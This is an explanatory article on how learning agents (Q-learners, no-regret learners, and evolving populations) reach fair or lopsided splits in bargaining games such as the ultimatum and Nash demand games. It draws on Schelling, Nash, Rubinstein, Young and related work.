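# Learning agents in implicit bargaining problems: when they settle on fair splits and when one exploits the other

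## Bargaining problems, learning agents, and what fair and exploitative mean

A bargaining problem arises when two sides would both gain by agreeing, but several agreements are possible and they prefer different ones. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the standard example of a house sale, in which the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer but he would like to pay no more than $16,000. Telling the seller that he will not pay more doesn't help him, because she knows that he would. But suppose he is buying on behalf of a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows this. She must then choose between $16,000 and no sale, so the buyer gets his price, unless she has already bound herself to take no less than $19,000. In that case neither can change their offer, and the house is not sold.

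Game theorists usually analyse bargaining problems by assuming that the players reason perfectly. Computer programs now face these problems too, and many start with no theory of bargaining and learn by trying a demand, observing the payoff and adjusting. Two such programs may end up near an even split, or one may end up with nearly everything. The outcome depends on how each program learns and on whether either can hold a position that the other has to adapt to.

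In the house sale, the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept are their reservation prices. Real bargainers usually hide theirs, but suppose both are known, with the buyer's at $20,000 and the seller's at $14,000. The $6,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from a sale compared with no sale. The disagreement point is what each side gets if talks fail, here a gain of zero for both. A price of $16,000 gives the buyer $4,000 of the surplus and the seller $2,000, while $19,000 gives them $1,000 and $5,000. At any price from $14,000 to $20,000, neither side can gain more unless the other gains less. These prices all lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes with that property, so efficiency alone cannot determine the price. As Schelling described the difficulty, at any price at least one side would have been willing to concede more, and the other side knows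 it.

Schelling's answer was that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. The buyer might bet a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 for the house would then cost him $21,001, more than it is worth to him, so he really would refuse to go higher. But Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. He also notes that a commitment only works if the other side learns of it in time. If two people bargain by post and each mails a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, they may be committed to incompatible offers.

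Bargaining is implicit when the terms emerge from what each side does, demands or refuses, rather than from an explicit, enforceable agreement. In Schelling's example, two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one, and one of them backs up. As each driver advances, the other learns something about what he will do next. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, applies the problem in the house sale to machine learning. A trained system has a built-in commitment to some trade-off between its owner's interests and other people's, whether or not the owner thought of it that way. Two systems trained separately by different owners can therefore meet with commitments as incompatible as the $16,000 and $19,000 in the house sale.

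### Three bargaining games

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) offers a split of a sum of money, say $10, and the other (the responder) accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should therefore accept $1, and a proposer who foresees this can offer $1 and keep $9. The game also has other equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither player would gain by changing only their own plan. For example, if the responder plans to refuse anything below $5, the proposer's best reply is to offer $5. But the responder's threat is empty, because refusing a $1 offer once it is made would cost them a dollar. This equilibrium is therefore not subgame perfect, which would require each player's plan to be worth carrying out at every point the game could reach.

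*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to solve a bargaining problem: deduce the solution from general properties it should have, or model the negotiation as a game and see how people would play it. The Nash demand game takes the second approach. Both players name a demand at the same time. If the demands fit within the $10, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly $10 is an equilibrium. Even $9 and $1 is as much an equilibrium as $5 and $5, since the player who asked for $1 would get nothing by asking for $2. Both players demanding the whole $10 is also an equilibrium, because both get nothing and neither can do better by changing their demand alone. The rules don't determine which equilibrium the players should expect. That has to come from custom, experience, or the way the players learn.

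In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), the players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes first. If player 2 refuses, a period passes and she makes the next proposal, and so on without limit. A share that arrives one period later is worth only a fraction δ1 of its value to player 1, and δ2 to player 2, so a δ close to 1 means patience. Many divisions are equilibria here too, as Ray (2006) explains in *Binding Agreements I*, because each player can plan to insist on a fixed share for ever. But a player who expects one half tomorrow should accept slightly more than δ times one half today, and a player who follows the plan to insist would refuse it. Subgame perfection rules out such plans and leaves exactly one division.

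To find it, let x be what player 1 keeps when he proposes and y what player 2 keeps when she proposes. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

x = 1 − δ2·y and y = 1 − δ1·x,

and solving the pair gives x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

If δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.8, player 1 keeps 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714, and player 2 gets 0.286. She could refuse and make the next offer herself, which would bring her 0.1/0.28, or 0.357, but a period later, when it is worth only 0.8 × 0.357, or 0.286, to her now. She therefore accepts at once, and the delay that determines the split never happens. If she had made the first proposal, she would have kept 0.357 and player 1 would have received 0.643, so most of his advantage comes from patience rather than from going first. For equally patient players, the first proposer's share simplifies to 1/(1 + δ). Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is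 a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates this share as two thirds at δ = 0.5 and 0.526 at δ = 0.9, so the benefit of moving first shrinks as both players become more patient. If the game stops after one round, it becomes the ultimatum game, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Information Bargaining*.

### Four standards of fairness

This leaves open which split is fair. Nash addressed that question with his other approach, which starts from general properties that a solution should have. *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) sets each side's payoff from not cooperating at zero and lets the two sides mix agreements by chance, so that a coin toss between two deals counts as a deal. The solution should leave no alternative that both sides would prefer, and it should treat them alike if their positions are alike. It should not change if unselected options are removed or if either side's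 payoff is measured in different units. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

Other economists kept some of these conditions, replaced others and arrived at different rules. Each rule is a welfare function, which scores outcomes by a standard of fairness or efficiency to pick one agreement out of many. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game called asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky to show how far these rules can diverge. Two players each choose a concert, B or S, and both would rather go together than apart. If both choose B, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

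In the table, V1 and V2 are the players' payoffs, and d1 and d2 are their disagreement payoffs, which are zero in this game. All four standards select only from outcomes on the Pareto frontier.

| Standard | Rule | Choice in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Maximise V1 + V2 | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | Maximise the smaller of V1 − d1 and V2 − d2 | (2, 2) |
| Nash | Maximise (V1 − d1) × (V2 − d2) | (3, 1.5) |
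| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Make (V1 − d1)/(V2 − d2) equal to (best V1 − d1)/(best V2 − d2) | (3, 1.5) |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices require mixing between B and S. Suppose the players toss a coin that both can see, and go together to B with probability p and to S otherwise. Their average payoffs are 2 + 2p for player 1 and 2 − p for player 2. The sum is 4 + p, which is largest when they always choose B. The smaller payoff is 2 − p, which is largest when they always choose S. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest at p = ½, where the payoffs are 3 and 1.5. Without mixing, B and S tie under the Nash standard, since 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 are both 4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule compares each player's gain with the most that player could get, which is 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. At p = ½, each gets three quarters of that maximum. Players who meet repeatedly can take turns between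 the two concerts instead of tossing a coin.

Some of the standards depend on the scale of the payoffs, which matters a good deal for artificial agents because a programmer chose their payoff numbers. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by ten doesn't change her preferences, but the agreements are now worth (4, 10) and (2, 20), so the utilitarian choice flips to S and the egalitarian choice flips to B. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still mix the two concerts equally, but each lacks another property that people have wanted from a standard of fairness. The Nash solution can leave one side worse off when more becomes available to share, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can shift when an option that nobody was going to choose disappears.

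This problem is specific to lopsided games. In the ordinary version of Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), choosing the concert by a fair coin toss gives each player 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues point out that this satisfies every impartial standard, meaning any standard whose result stays the same if the players swap labels. Dividing a fixed sum of money is a different special case, because every split of $10 has the same total. The utilitarian standard therefore ranks all splits equally, while the other three all give $5 each. In the house sale, they would give $17,000.

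### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learner is a program that chooses an action, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Q-learning is one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. The program keeps a table of estimates, called Q-values, for each action in each situation. Each Q-value estimates the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting well afterwards. After every move, the program shifts the relevant estimate part of the way towards the latest result. If the estimate for an action is 2, the action brings 0 and no later reward follows, and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 1.8. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random in case an old estimate is wrong.

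This works well with one learner in a fixed environment, because the values it is estimating do not change. With a second learner, they do. Programmers often treat the other player as part of the environment, and Garrido-Merchán stresses that this is right while the other player's behaviour is fixed and wrong as soon as that player is learning too. An independent learner adjusts from its own rewards and shares no training objective with its counterpart. If the counterpart is also learning, the independent learner is averaging over experience with an opponent who no longer behaves that way.

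In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, suppose both players start by choosing B half the time. For player 1, B brings 2 on average and S brings 1, so he drifts towards B. For player 2, B brings 0.5 and S brings 1, so she drifts towards S, and together they move towards the outcome in which both get nothing. If player 1's share of B passes two thirds first, B becomes the better choice for player 2 and she starts moving towards it. If player 2's share of B falls below one third first, S becomes the better choice for player 1 and he starts moving towards S. The players have bargained over which concert to attend without making any offers. Their learning rates and early luck determined who gave way, as the board of directors does in Schelling's example.

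Learners are also not guaranteed to settle. Garrido-Merchán reviews a proof about a broad class of simple learning rules, in which each player knows only its own payoffs and sees how the others act. No rule in this class reaches equilibrium in every game. When learners do settle, that alone does not show who got the better deal.

### Three senses of "exploitative"

People who write about bargaining agents use "exploit" in at least three senses, and an outcome can be exploitative in one sense but not another.

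In one sense, a split is exploitative if no impartial standard would choose it. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with two possible agreements, one worth 15 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, the other worth 1 and 11. The agreement at (1, 11) is on the Pareto frontier, since player 2 cannot get 11 any other way. But no impartial standard would choose it, because it more than halves the total, widens the gap between the players and lowers the smaller payoff from 10 to 1. Player 1 loses 14 points so that player 2 can gain one. Many hard bargains are not exploitative in this strict sense. The (4, 1) outcome in Bach or Stravinsky is lopsided, but player 1 can defend it because it gives the largest total. When the players are dividing a fixed sum, even a split of $9 and $1 does not count as exploitative, because the utilitarian standard ranks all splits equally. In that case it makes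 more sense to ask how far the split is from half.

Another is a deal that leaves one side worse off than no deal. Lin and colleagues describe the disagreement point as what gives each player the power to refuse, and a player who uses that power properly can never end up below it. The seller who takes $16,000 gets the smaller share of the surplus but is still $2,000 better off than if she had kept the house. A buyer who pays $21,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him loses $1,000. Hard bargaining alone cannot explain his loss. He must have misjudged the value, believed something false, or failed to stick to his own limit, and programs can also fail to stick to their limits.

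In the remaining sense of exploitation, one side gains by steering what the other learns. Suppose two players of Bach or Stravinsky have settled on S, and player 2 is a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 who never experiments. Her estimates are 2 for S and 0.5 for B. Player 1 now switches to B and stays there. Player 2 keeps choosing S and getting 0, so her estimate for S shrinks by a tenth each round. After 14 rounds it is down to 0.46, and she switches to B. Player 1 has given up 28 points by then, but he now earns 4 a round instead of 2, so he makes up the loss in another 14 rounds and is ahead after that. This is commitment in Schelling's sense, except that player 2 only has to learn from her payoffs and does not have to understand the commitment.

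Some algorithms calculate how to steer the other learner. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) adds a term to each update that accounts for how a change in its own policy will alter the other learner's next update. Stastny and colleagues describe this as an attempt to shape the other side's learning. Steering can also support cooperation, for instance by teaching the other player that betrayal will leave it worse off, so it is exploitative only when the steerer gains at the learner's expense. Player 2's case meets this condition because her payoff fell from 2 to 1. However, she is still better off than with no agreement, and (4, 1) is also the best outcome by the utilitarian standard.

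## Learners in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, fully rational players who care only about money would settle on a tiny offer. But Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, summarise experiments in which most offers are between 40% and 50% of the money and responders often refuse offers below 20%. People may play this way because they value fairness, but they may also have learned to by trial and error, which doesn't always lead to the same choices as careful reasoning. Simulated learners are useful for testing the trial-and-error explanation because the researcher knows exactly what they are built to maximise.

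### Why responders are slow to learn to accept

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studies a version of the ultimatum game with only two offers. A high offer gives each player 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and gives both nothing otherwise. The subgame perfect outcome is a low offer that the responder accepts. But high offers are also an equilibrium if at least a third of responders would refuse a low one, because a low offer then earns the proposer at most 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average.

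The learners are two large populations, one of proposers and one of responders, who meet at random. Let x be the share of proposers who offer high, and y the share of responders who would accept a low offer. A high offer earns 2 and a low offer earns 3y. Willingness to accept a low offer only matters to a responder who receives one, which happens with probability 1 − x, and it is then worth 1. In the replicator dynamic, a model borrowed from biology, strategies that earn more than the population average spread and the others shrink:

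dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

Gale and colleagues show that a simple learning rule produces the same equations. Each player keeps a strategy as long as its payoff meets a randomly varying aspiration level, and otherwise copies the strategy of a random member of the same population.

The important part is the factor 1 − x in the second equation. If 99% of proposers offer high, a responder who would refuse low offers loses only 0.01 per game on average, so the share of refusers hardly shrinks. But it does still shrink, and if low offers keep turning up, even this weak pressure could eventually remove the refusers. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise. In each population, a small fraction of players pick up a strategy at random, perhaps because they have confused this game with another one. If n1 is the noise among proposers and n2 the noise among responders, the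 equations become approximately

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) + n1(½ − x) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x) + n2(½ − y).

Noise among proposers produces low offers, which make refusing more costly. Noise among responders produces new refusers and pulls their population towards an even mix. Against an even mix a low offer earns only 1.5, so proposers do better to offer high. Whether high offers last depends on which effect is stronger. Setting both rates to zero, with x close to 1, gives

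n2/n1 = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)].

For y between ½ and ⅔, the right-hand side is never below 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. High offers can therefore last only if responders are at least about six times as noisy as proposers, although both noise levels can be tiny. If responders are ten times as noisy, the equation has two solutions. At the stable one, about 53% of responders would accept a low offer. The other is a tipping point at 64%, above which the population moves towards low offers. The low-offer outcome is stable at any noise ratio, so the result also depends on where the population starts.

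Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier than proposers because they assume that players make fewer learning mistakes when more money depends on the choice. When nearly everyone offers high, a proposer who switches to a low offer loses about 0.4 on average, while a responder's choice makes almost no difference to their payoff. Responders then have little reason to pay attention, which keeps the high offers stable.

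The result depends on the payoffs and the learning rule. If an accepted low offer gives the proposer 5 instead of 3, it earns an average of 2.5 against an even mix of responders, and high offers collapse at any noise ratio. High offers also collapse if responders all switch to the better strategy at once, however small its advantage, so the argument requires learners that respond weakly to weak incentives.

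### From two offers to forty

Gale and colleagues also simulated a game with a pie of 40 units and offers from 1 to 40, in which each responder has a minimum acceptable offer. Every strategy was equally common at the start. When responders were at least ten times as noisy as proposers, the most common offer settled at 9, a little over 20% of the pie. It settled at 7 when both sides were equally noisy, at 2 or 3 when responders had a tenth of the proposers' noise, and at 1 when they had a hundredth. When noise depended on the stakes, the most common offer was 9 at all sixteen settings they report.

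Some of these outcomes took a long time to appear. In one simulation with proposers ten times as noisy as responders, the population seemed to have settled at an offer of 7, with the shares steady to five decimal places, but the offer later fell to 2.

This kind of learning can explain why responders get much more than the minimum, but 9 out of 40 is still far from half. Gale and colleagues made the even split the habit of up to 95% of the noisy players, but the outcome barely changed. Responders who hold out for 20 miss almost every deal, so the others soon stop copying them. The researchers suspect that people bring more generous habits into the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where power is usually less one-sided.

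The working paper *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that low offers are easier to sustain than high ones because the proposer has more to lose by going lower still. Suppose all responders accept the current offer and the proposer considers cutting it by one unit. At an offer of 5 out of 40, the proposer keeps 35, so the cut stops being worthwhile once 1 in 36 responders would refuse it. At an even split of 20, 1 in 21 would have to refuse, which is a larger share of responders.

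### When a refusal can change the next offer

In these populations, a responder who refuses a low offer helps other responders but gains nothing, because the next proposer is someone else. With a fixed partner, refusing can bring a better offer next time. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) models pairs who choose between high and low offers and demands, and who can react to the partner's last move. Fair play is not evolutionarily stable in a single round, because unfair players can invade a fair population, but it can be stable in repeated play.

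The strategy that sustains fairness depends on how long the game is likely to last. In short games, both sides can copy the other's last move. In long games, the responder has to demand the fair share every time, because a proposer can exploit a responder who copies. A proposer who switches to low offers loses one deal, but the responder then lowers their demand and the proposer collects the larger share from then on. If enough rounds are left, the proposer gains more from those larger shares than they lost on the one deal.

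Zheng and colleagues asked whether Q-learners could discover fair play on their own. Two learners divide a pie of size 1. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder sets one of the same three numbers as the minimum it will accept. They swap roles each round, and each has one table of Q-values for proposing and another for responding. The state is the offer and minimum from the previous round, which gives nine possible states. The learners explore at random 1% of the time, and the researchers measured the learners' behaviour after 100 million rounds.

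The outcome depended on the learning rate and on the discount factor, the weight on future rewards.

| Learning rate | Discount factor | Typical long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly offers and minimums of 0.5, sometimes both 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Offers and minimums of 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Unstable, with some offers of 0.5 to responders who would accept 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything and proposers choose almost at random |

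The discount factor affects whether a responder gains by refusing a low offer. Suppose the roles are fixed (which gave similar results) and the responder gets 0.3 every round. With a discount factor of 0.9, always accepting is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. If one refusal led the proposer to offer 0.5 from the next round on, refusing would be worth 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5. With a discount factor of 0.1, accepting is worth 0.33 and refusing only 0.06. Refusing is worth more than accepting only when the discount factor is above 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

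If the low offer is 0.45 instead of 0.3, the break-even discount factor rises to 0.9, because the responder has less to gain from holding out. The simulations show the same pattern. With the discount factor at 0.9, nearly all choices were fair when the low offer was 0.1, about 80% when it was 0.25, and roughly half when it was 0.45.

Refusing a low offer doesn't always work, and timing matters. In the first 60,000 rounds or so, the learners drop the combinations that fail to produce deals. After that, a responder who is getting 0.3 sometimes demands at least 0.5. If the proposer raises its offer, the pair stays at the even split. If it doesn't, the responder goes back to accepting 0.3 and the pair stays at that split. Later, once the proposer's estimates have settled, a single refusal has little effect. The proposer then values the low offer at 7 and the fair one at 5, and at a learning rate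 of 0.1, one refusal only lowers the 7 to 6.75.

A high learning rate makes the proposer's offer easier to change through refusals, but it also makes the pair less stable. Zheng and colleagues calculate that one refusal is enough to change a settled proposer's offer if the learning rate exceeds 0.2/(0.7 − 0.5γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.8. A proposer with a higher learning rate may raise its offer because of one random refusal, even if the responder would have gone back to accepting 0.3.

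Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of long-term reward is enough to explain fair behaviour, which seems too strong as a claim about people. Their learners had no option between 0.3 and 0.5, so the smallest demand above 0.3 was half. In the simulations by Gale and colleagues, which had forty possible offers, responders got much less than half. In a later review, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that other models of limited rationality may produce the same behaviour and that direct tests on people are still lacking.

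The result also depends on what the proposer remembers. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran a version in which the proposer's state was only its own last offer. When both learners maximised only money, fair splits disappeared and the pair settled on 0.3. A likely reason is that the proposer's state was the same whether the responder had accepted or refused, so it couldn't learn to raise its offer specifically after a refusal.

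### Adding fairness to the reward

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave both learners a fairness goal and restored the proposer's full memory. Each learner has one table of Q-values for money and another for fairness, and it adds them with weight 1 − ω on money and ω on fairness. A learner receives the fairness reward, r, whenever the two players earn the same amount. The roles are fixed, and the offers are again 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8.

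As ω rises, proposers offer 0.5 more reliably. Responders are less predictable. With r = 0.2, they mostly demand 0.5 when ω is 0.2, mostly accept a minimum of 0.3 when ω is 0.5, and favour 0.5 again when ω is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues call the responders in the middle range "forgiving".

The payoffs explain most of this. At low ω, a proposer that meets a responder with a minimum of 0.3 tends to cut its offer to 0.3, so the responder needs a high minimum to protect its share. Above about ω = 0.3, the proposer's fairness goal keeps the offer at 0.5, and the responder's minimum matters only when the proposer makes a low offer by random exploration. Accepting an offer of 0.3 is then worth (1 − ω) × 0.3, while refusing it is worth ω × 0.2, because two payoffs of zero count as equal. Accepting is better until ω reaches 0.6. At ω = 0.5, accepting is worth 0.15 and refusing 0.10, while at ω = 0.8,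 accepting is worth 0.06 and refusing 0.16.

The forgiving responders lose almost nothing, since nearly every offer they get is 0.5. Strict responders appear at high ω partly because the researchers defined fairness so that a failed deal earns the same fairness reward as an even split. When ω is close to 1, responders choose all three minimums about equally often, including 0.8, which blocks the deal.

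A fairness goal on one side can be enough to produce an even split. Zhang and colleagues also gave the goal only to the responder and paired it with the money-maximising proposer that remembers only its own last offer. That proposer had settled on offering 0.3 when neither side had a fairness goal, but it moved to 0.5 when fairness had enough weight in the responder's reward. The responder's threat to refuse had become credible, because refusing a low offer now gave the responder more reward than accepting it.

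### Learning from hindsight

In *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, Kamp and Fish (2024) studied learners that reliably reach agreements, though often unequal ones. Their setting is wage bargaining between a firm and a job candidate who are equally entitled to the surplus. With one round of bargaining, this is a version of the ultimatum game in which one side chooses an offer and the other chooses the minimum it will accept at the same time.

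Both sides use Follow the Regularized Leader. After each round, the learner calculates what every possible choice would have earned in total against the other side's past moves. It then subtracts a penalty, called the regularisation, from every choice except a fixed reference point, and picks the choice with the highest result. The penalty pulls the learner towards the reference point. Kamp and Fish prove that one version of the algorithm is no-regret, meaning that over time it does nearly as well on average as the best single strategy in hindsight. Their convergence result uses a different penalty, so small that it only breaks ties. Any remaining ties go to the highest offer or the highest minimum.

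In the one-round game, these learners always end up at the lowest of three numbers: the proposer's first offer, the responder's first minimum and the responder's reference point. If they are dividing 10 units and those numbers are 5, 2 and 7, they end up at 2.

| Round | Offer | Responder's minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Responder gets 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | No deal |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | Responder gets 5 |
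| 4 onwards | 2 | 2 | Responder gets 2 |

After round 1, the proposer calculates that an offer of 2 would have been enough. For the responder, every minimum up to 5 would have earned the same, so the tie-breaking rule selects 5. In round 2 the proposer therefore offers 2, the responder requires 5, and the deal fails. Over both rounds, offering 5 would have earned the proposer 10 and offering 2 only 8, so it returns to 5. A minimum of 2 would have earned the responder 7 and a minimum of 5 only 5, so it drops to 2. After round 3, offering 2 has the higher total for the proposer (16 against 15), so it switches to 2, and neither side changes again.

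The responder lowered its minimum just as its refusals were working. If it had kept the minimum at 5, the proposer would have kept offering 5. But the algorithm treats the proposer's past offers as fixed when it compares minimums in hindsight, so it cannot account for a refusal improving the next offer. A lower minimum accepts every offer that a higher one accepts and possibly more, so it never looks worse in this comparison. The Q-learners could learn that refusing is worthwhile because their estimates include the value of the state that follows a refusal.

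This is how candidates of equal merit end up with different wages. If a firm opens with 5, a candidate who starts with a minimum of 2 ends up with 2, while one who starts with 5 ends up with 5, provided each candidate's reference point is no lower than their starting minimum. Starting above 5 doesn't help, because the result can't exceed the firm's first offer. The rule for ties can matter just as much. If both sides open at 5 but the responder's reference point is 1, every minimum up to 5 earns the same in round 1, so the penalty breaks the tie in favor of 1, and the responder eventually gets 1.

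Kamp and Fish also simulated a two-round game in which the responder can make a counter-offer. The learners reached an equilibrium from every starting point tested, and the split was usually unequal.

### What moves the split towards or away from half

In all these models, the responder's share depends on how long it keeps refusing low offers and whether the proposer adapts to the refusals. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) tests persistence directly by having two fixed partners play the small game with high and low offers. Each player repeats its last action if the payoff met its aspiration, and otherwise switches with some probability. Aspirations follow recent payoffs and are occasionally shifted by random shocks.

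When the shocks are rare and aspirations change slowly, these players almost always reach a deal, but the theory doesn't favour either split. How often each occurs depends on the size and direction of the shocks. In Napel's main simulation, the players split equally in about 62% of rounds, the proposer got the larger share in 37%, and the deal failed in the rest. A player who was more likely to repeat an action after a disappointing payoff earned more on average, though deals failed more often when both players were stubborn. Gale and colleagues found a similar advantage in their populations, where high offers are more likely to survive if proposers learn faster than responders.

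A responder that learns from its own payoffs does better when it adjusts slowly, gives future rewards a high weight, and faces a proposer whose memory includes refusals. A responder that judges its choices against a fixed record of past offers tends to keep making whatever concession it made early on.

However, none of these features makes half special. The Q-learners reached it when half was the next option above a low offer, and the hindsight learners reached it only when half happened to be the lowest of their three starting numbers. The learners with a fairness goal reached it because their designers had rewarded equal payoffs.

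## Populations that learn a customary split from past deals

*An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993), by the economist H. Peyton Young, describes agents who play the Nash demand game, in which both sides name their demands at once. The agents learn from the record of other agents' deals rather than from their own payoffs. An even split stands out in this model because it is the custom that occasional random mistakes are least likely to overturn. Nothing in the ultimatum game models singled out an even split.

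### How a custom forms and moves

Agastya (1994), in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*, restates the model step by step. Picture landlords and tenants who divide a harvest, with demands in whole percentages. Each season goes as follows:

1. One landlord and one tenant meet at random.
2. Each looks at a random sample of the recent deals on record.
3. Each makes the demand that would have earned the most, on average, against the other side's demands in that sample.
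4. Occasionally, one of them makes a mistake and demands something else.
5. The new pair of demands joins the record, and the oldest pair drops out.

Suppose every deal on record gave the landlord 60 and the tenant 40. In any sample a landlord draws, the tenants demanded 40, so his best reply is to demand 60. Likewise, a tenant's best reply is to demand 40. If no one makes a mistake, the same split repeats forever, and Agastya calls such a state a convention. Any split can become a convention. If each side samples less than half of the record, the agents reach some convention from any starting point, but which one depends partly on chance.

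Now suppose a few tenants demand 41 by mistake. A landlord who finds these demands in a share q of his sample can keep asking for 60, which earns 60 × (1 − q) on average, or ask for 59 and always get it. He switches to 59 once q reaches 1/60. A tenant who sees landlords demanding 61 switches to 39 once their share reaches 1/40. If both sides sample 120 deals, a landlord concedes after two mistaken demands and a tenant after three. Either side gives up one point by conceding, but the landlord concedes sooner because he loses more when a deal fails. Once enough landlords ask for 59, tenants see those demands in their samples and start asking for 41, so the customary split shifts in the tenants' favor.

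At an even split, both sides keep demanding half until the share of mistaken demands reaches 1/50. At any other split, the better-off side changes its demand at a lower share, so the even split is the hardest to displace.

Because mistakes keep happening, the population never settles for good, but it spends more time at some conventions than at others. A convention is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero. For each convention, there is a smallest total number of mistakes that would make all the others lead to it, and the convention with the lowest total is stochastically stable. But the rarer mistakes are, the longer the population takes to get there, because cutting the mistake rate to a tenth makes any particular run of three mistakes a thousand times rarer.

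The same reasoning leads to the Nash solution when the two sides value their shares differently. Let u(x) be the value of a share x to a landlord, w(1 − x) the value of the rest to a tenant, and d the smallest step between demands. A landlord gives way when the share of mistaken demands reaches [u(x) − u(x − d)]/u(x). For small d, the two sides are equally hard to move where

u′(x)/u(x) = w′(1 − x)/w(1 − x),

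which is also the condition for maximising the product u(x) × w(1 − x). If landlords value a share at its square root, so that each extra bit is worth less to them, while tenants value theirs in proportion, the landlords' customary share falls to a third.

### Why larger samples bring a larger share

Agents who look at more past deals are harder to move, because a few odd demands make up a smaller part of a large sample. If landlords sample 120 deals and tenants sample 80, then at an even split the formula gives 120/50 = 2.4 mistakes to move a landlord and 80/50 = 1.6 to move a tenant, so tenants are easier to get to accept less. When landlords get 60 and tenants get 40, both numbers are 2. The customary split therefore matches the ratio of the sample sizes when the value each side places on its share is proportional to the share's size.

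In his own extension, Agastya lets agents collect part of whatever the two demands leave over, and finds that the side that can collect more of it gets less in the long run. If landlords collect half of any leftover and tenants none, the landlords' customary share is a third. A landlord who cuts his demand by one point expects to get half a point back, so he gives way after fewer mistakes by tenants.

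### How the type of mistake changes the standard

In a contract game, the two sides must name the same contract or both get nothing, whereas in the Nash demand game they still make a deal if their demands leave part of the total unclaimed. *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2010) gives an example with three contracts, worth (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1) to sides A and B. The Nash standard picks (5, 60), because 5 × 60 = 300 is the largest product. Kalai-Smorodinsky picks (12, 20), which gives each side a third of its best possible payoff.

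If mistakes are random, an agent may name any contract, even one that is bad for its own side. Suppose the custom is (36, 1) and a few agents on side A name (5, 60) by mistake. Agents on side B can then gamble on getting 60 instead of accepting 1. The gamble breaks even when 1 in 61 agents on side A makes this mistake. To dislodge (12, 20), by contrast, a quarter of one side must make a mistake. Young (1996) explains more generally, in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, that a few shocks are enough to make the most dissatisfied group try something different.

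Naidu and colleagues find it more plausible that people deviate on purpose, for example when an employer locks out workers whose demands it considers too high. Intentional deviators only ask for contracts that would be better for their own side, and it takes far more deviators to get the other side to accept a worse contract. When the customary contract is (12, 20), side A gives in to (5, 60) only if at least 12/17 of side B, about 71%, insists on it.

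For each contract, the table gives the sum of the shares of agents who must deviate to move the populations there from the other two contracts by the easiest route. The contract with the lowest total in each column is the stochastically stable one when the two populations are the same size.

| Contract | Random mistakes | Intentional deviations |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 60) | 0.27 | 1.46 |
| (12, 20) | 0.17 | 1.50 |
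| (36, 1) | 0.37 | 1.69 |

The 0.17, for example, is 5/41 + 1/21. If 5/41 of side B name (36, 1) by mistake, the population can move from (5, 60) to (36, 1). If 1/21 of side A then name (12, 20), the population can move on to (12, 20). Random mistakes therefore lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice, and intentional deviations lead to the Nash choice. In the Nash demand game, both lead to the Nash solution if the populations are equally large.

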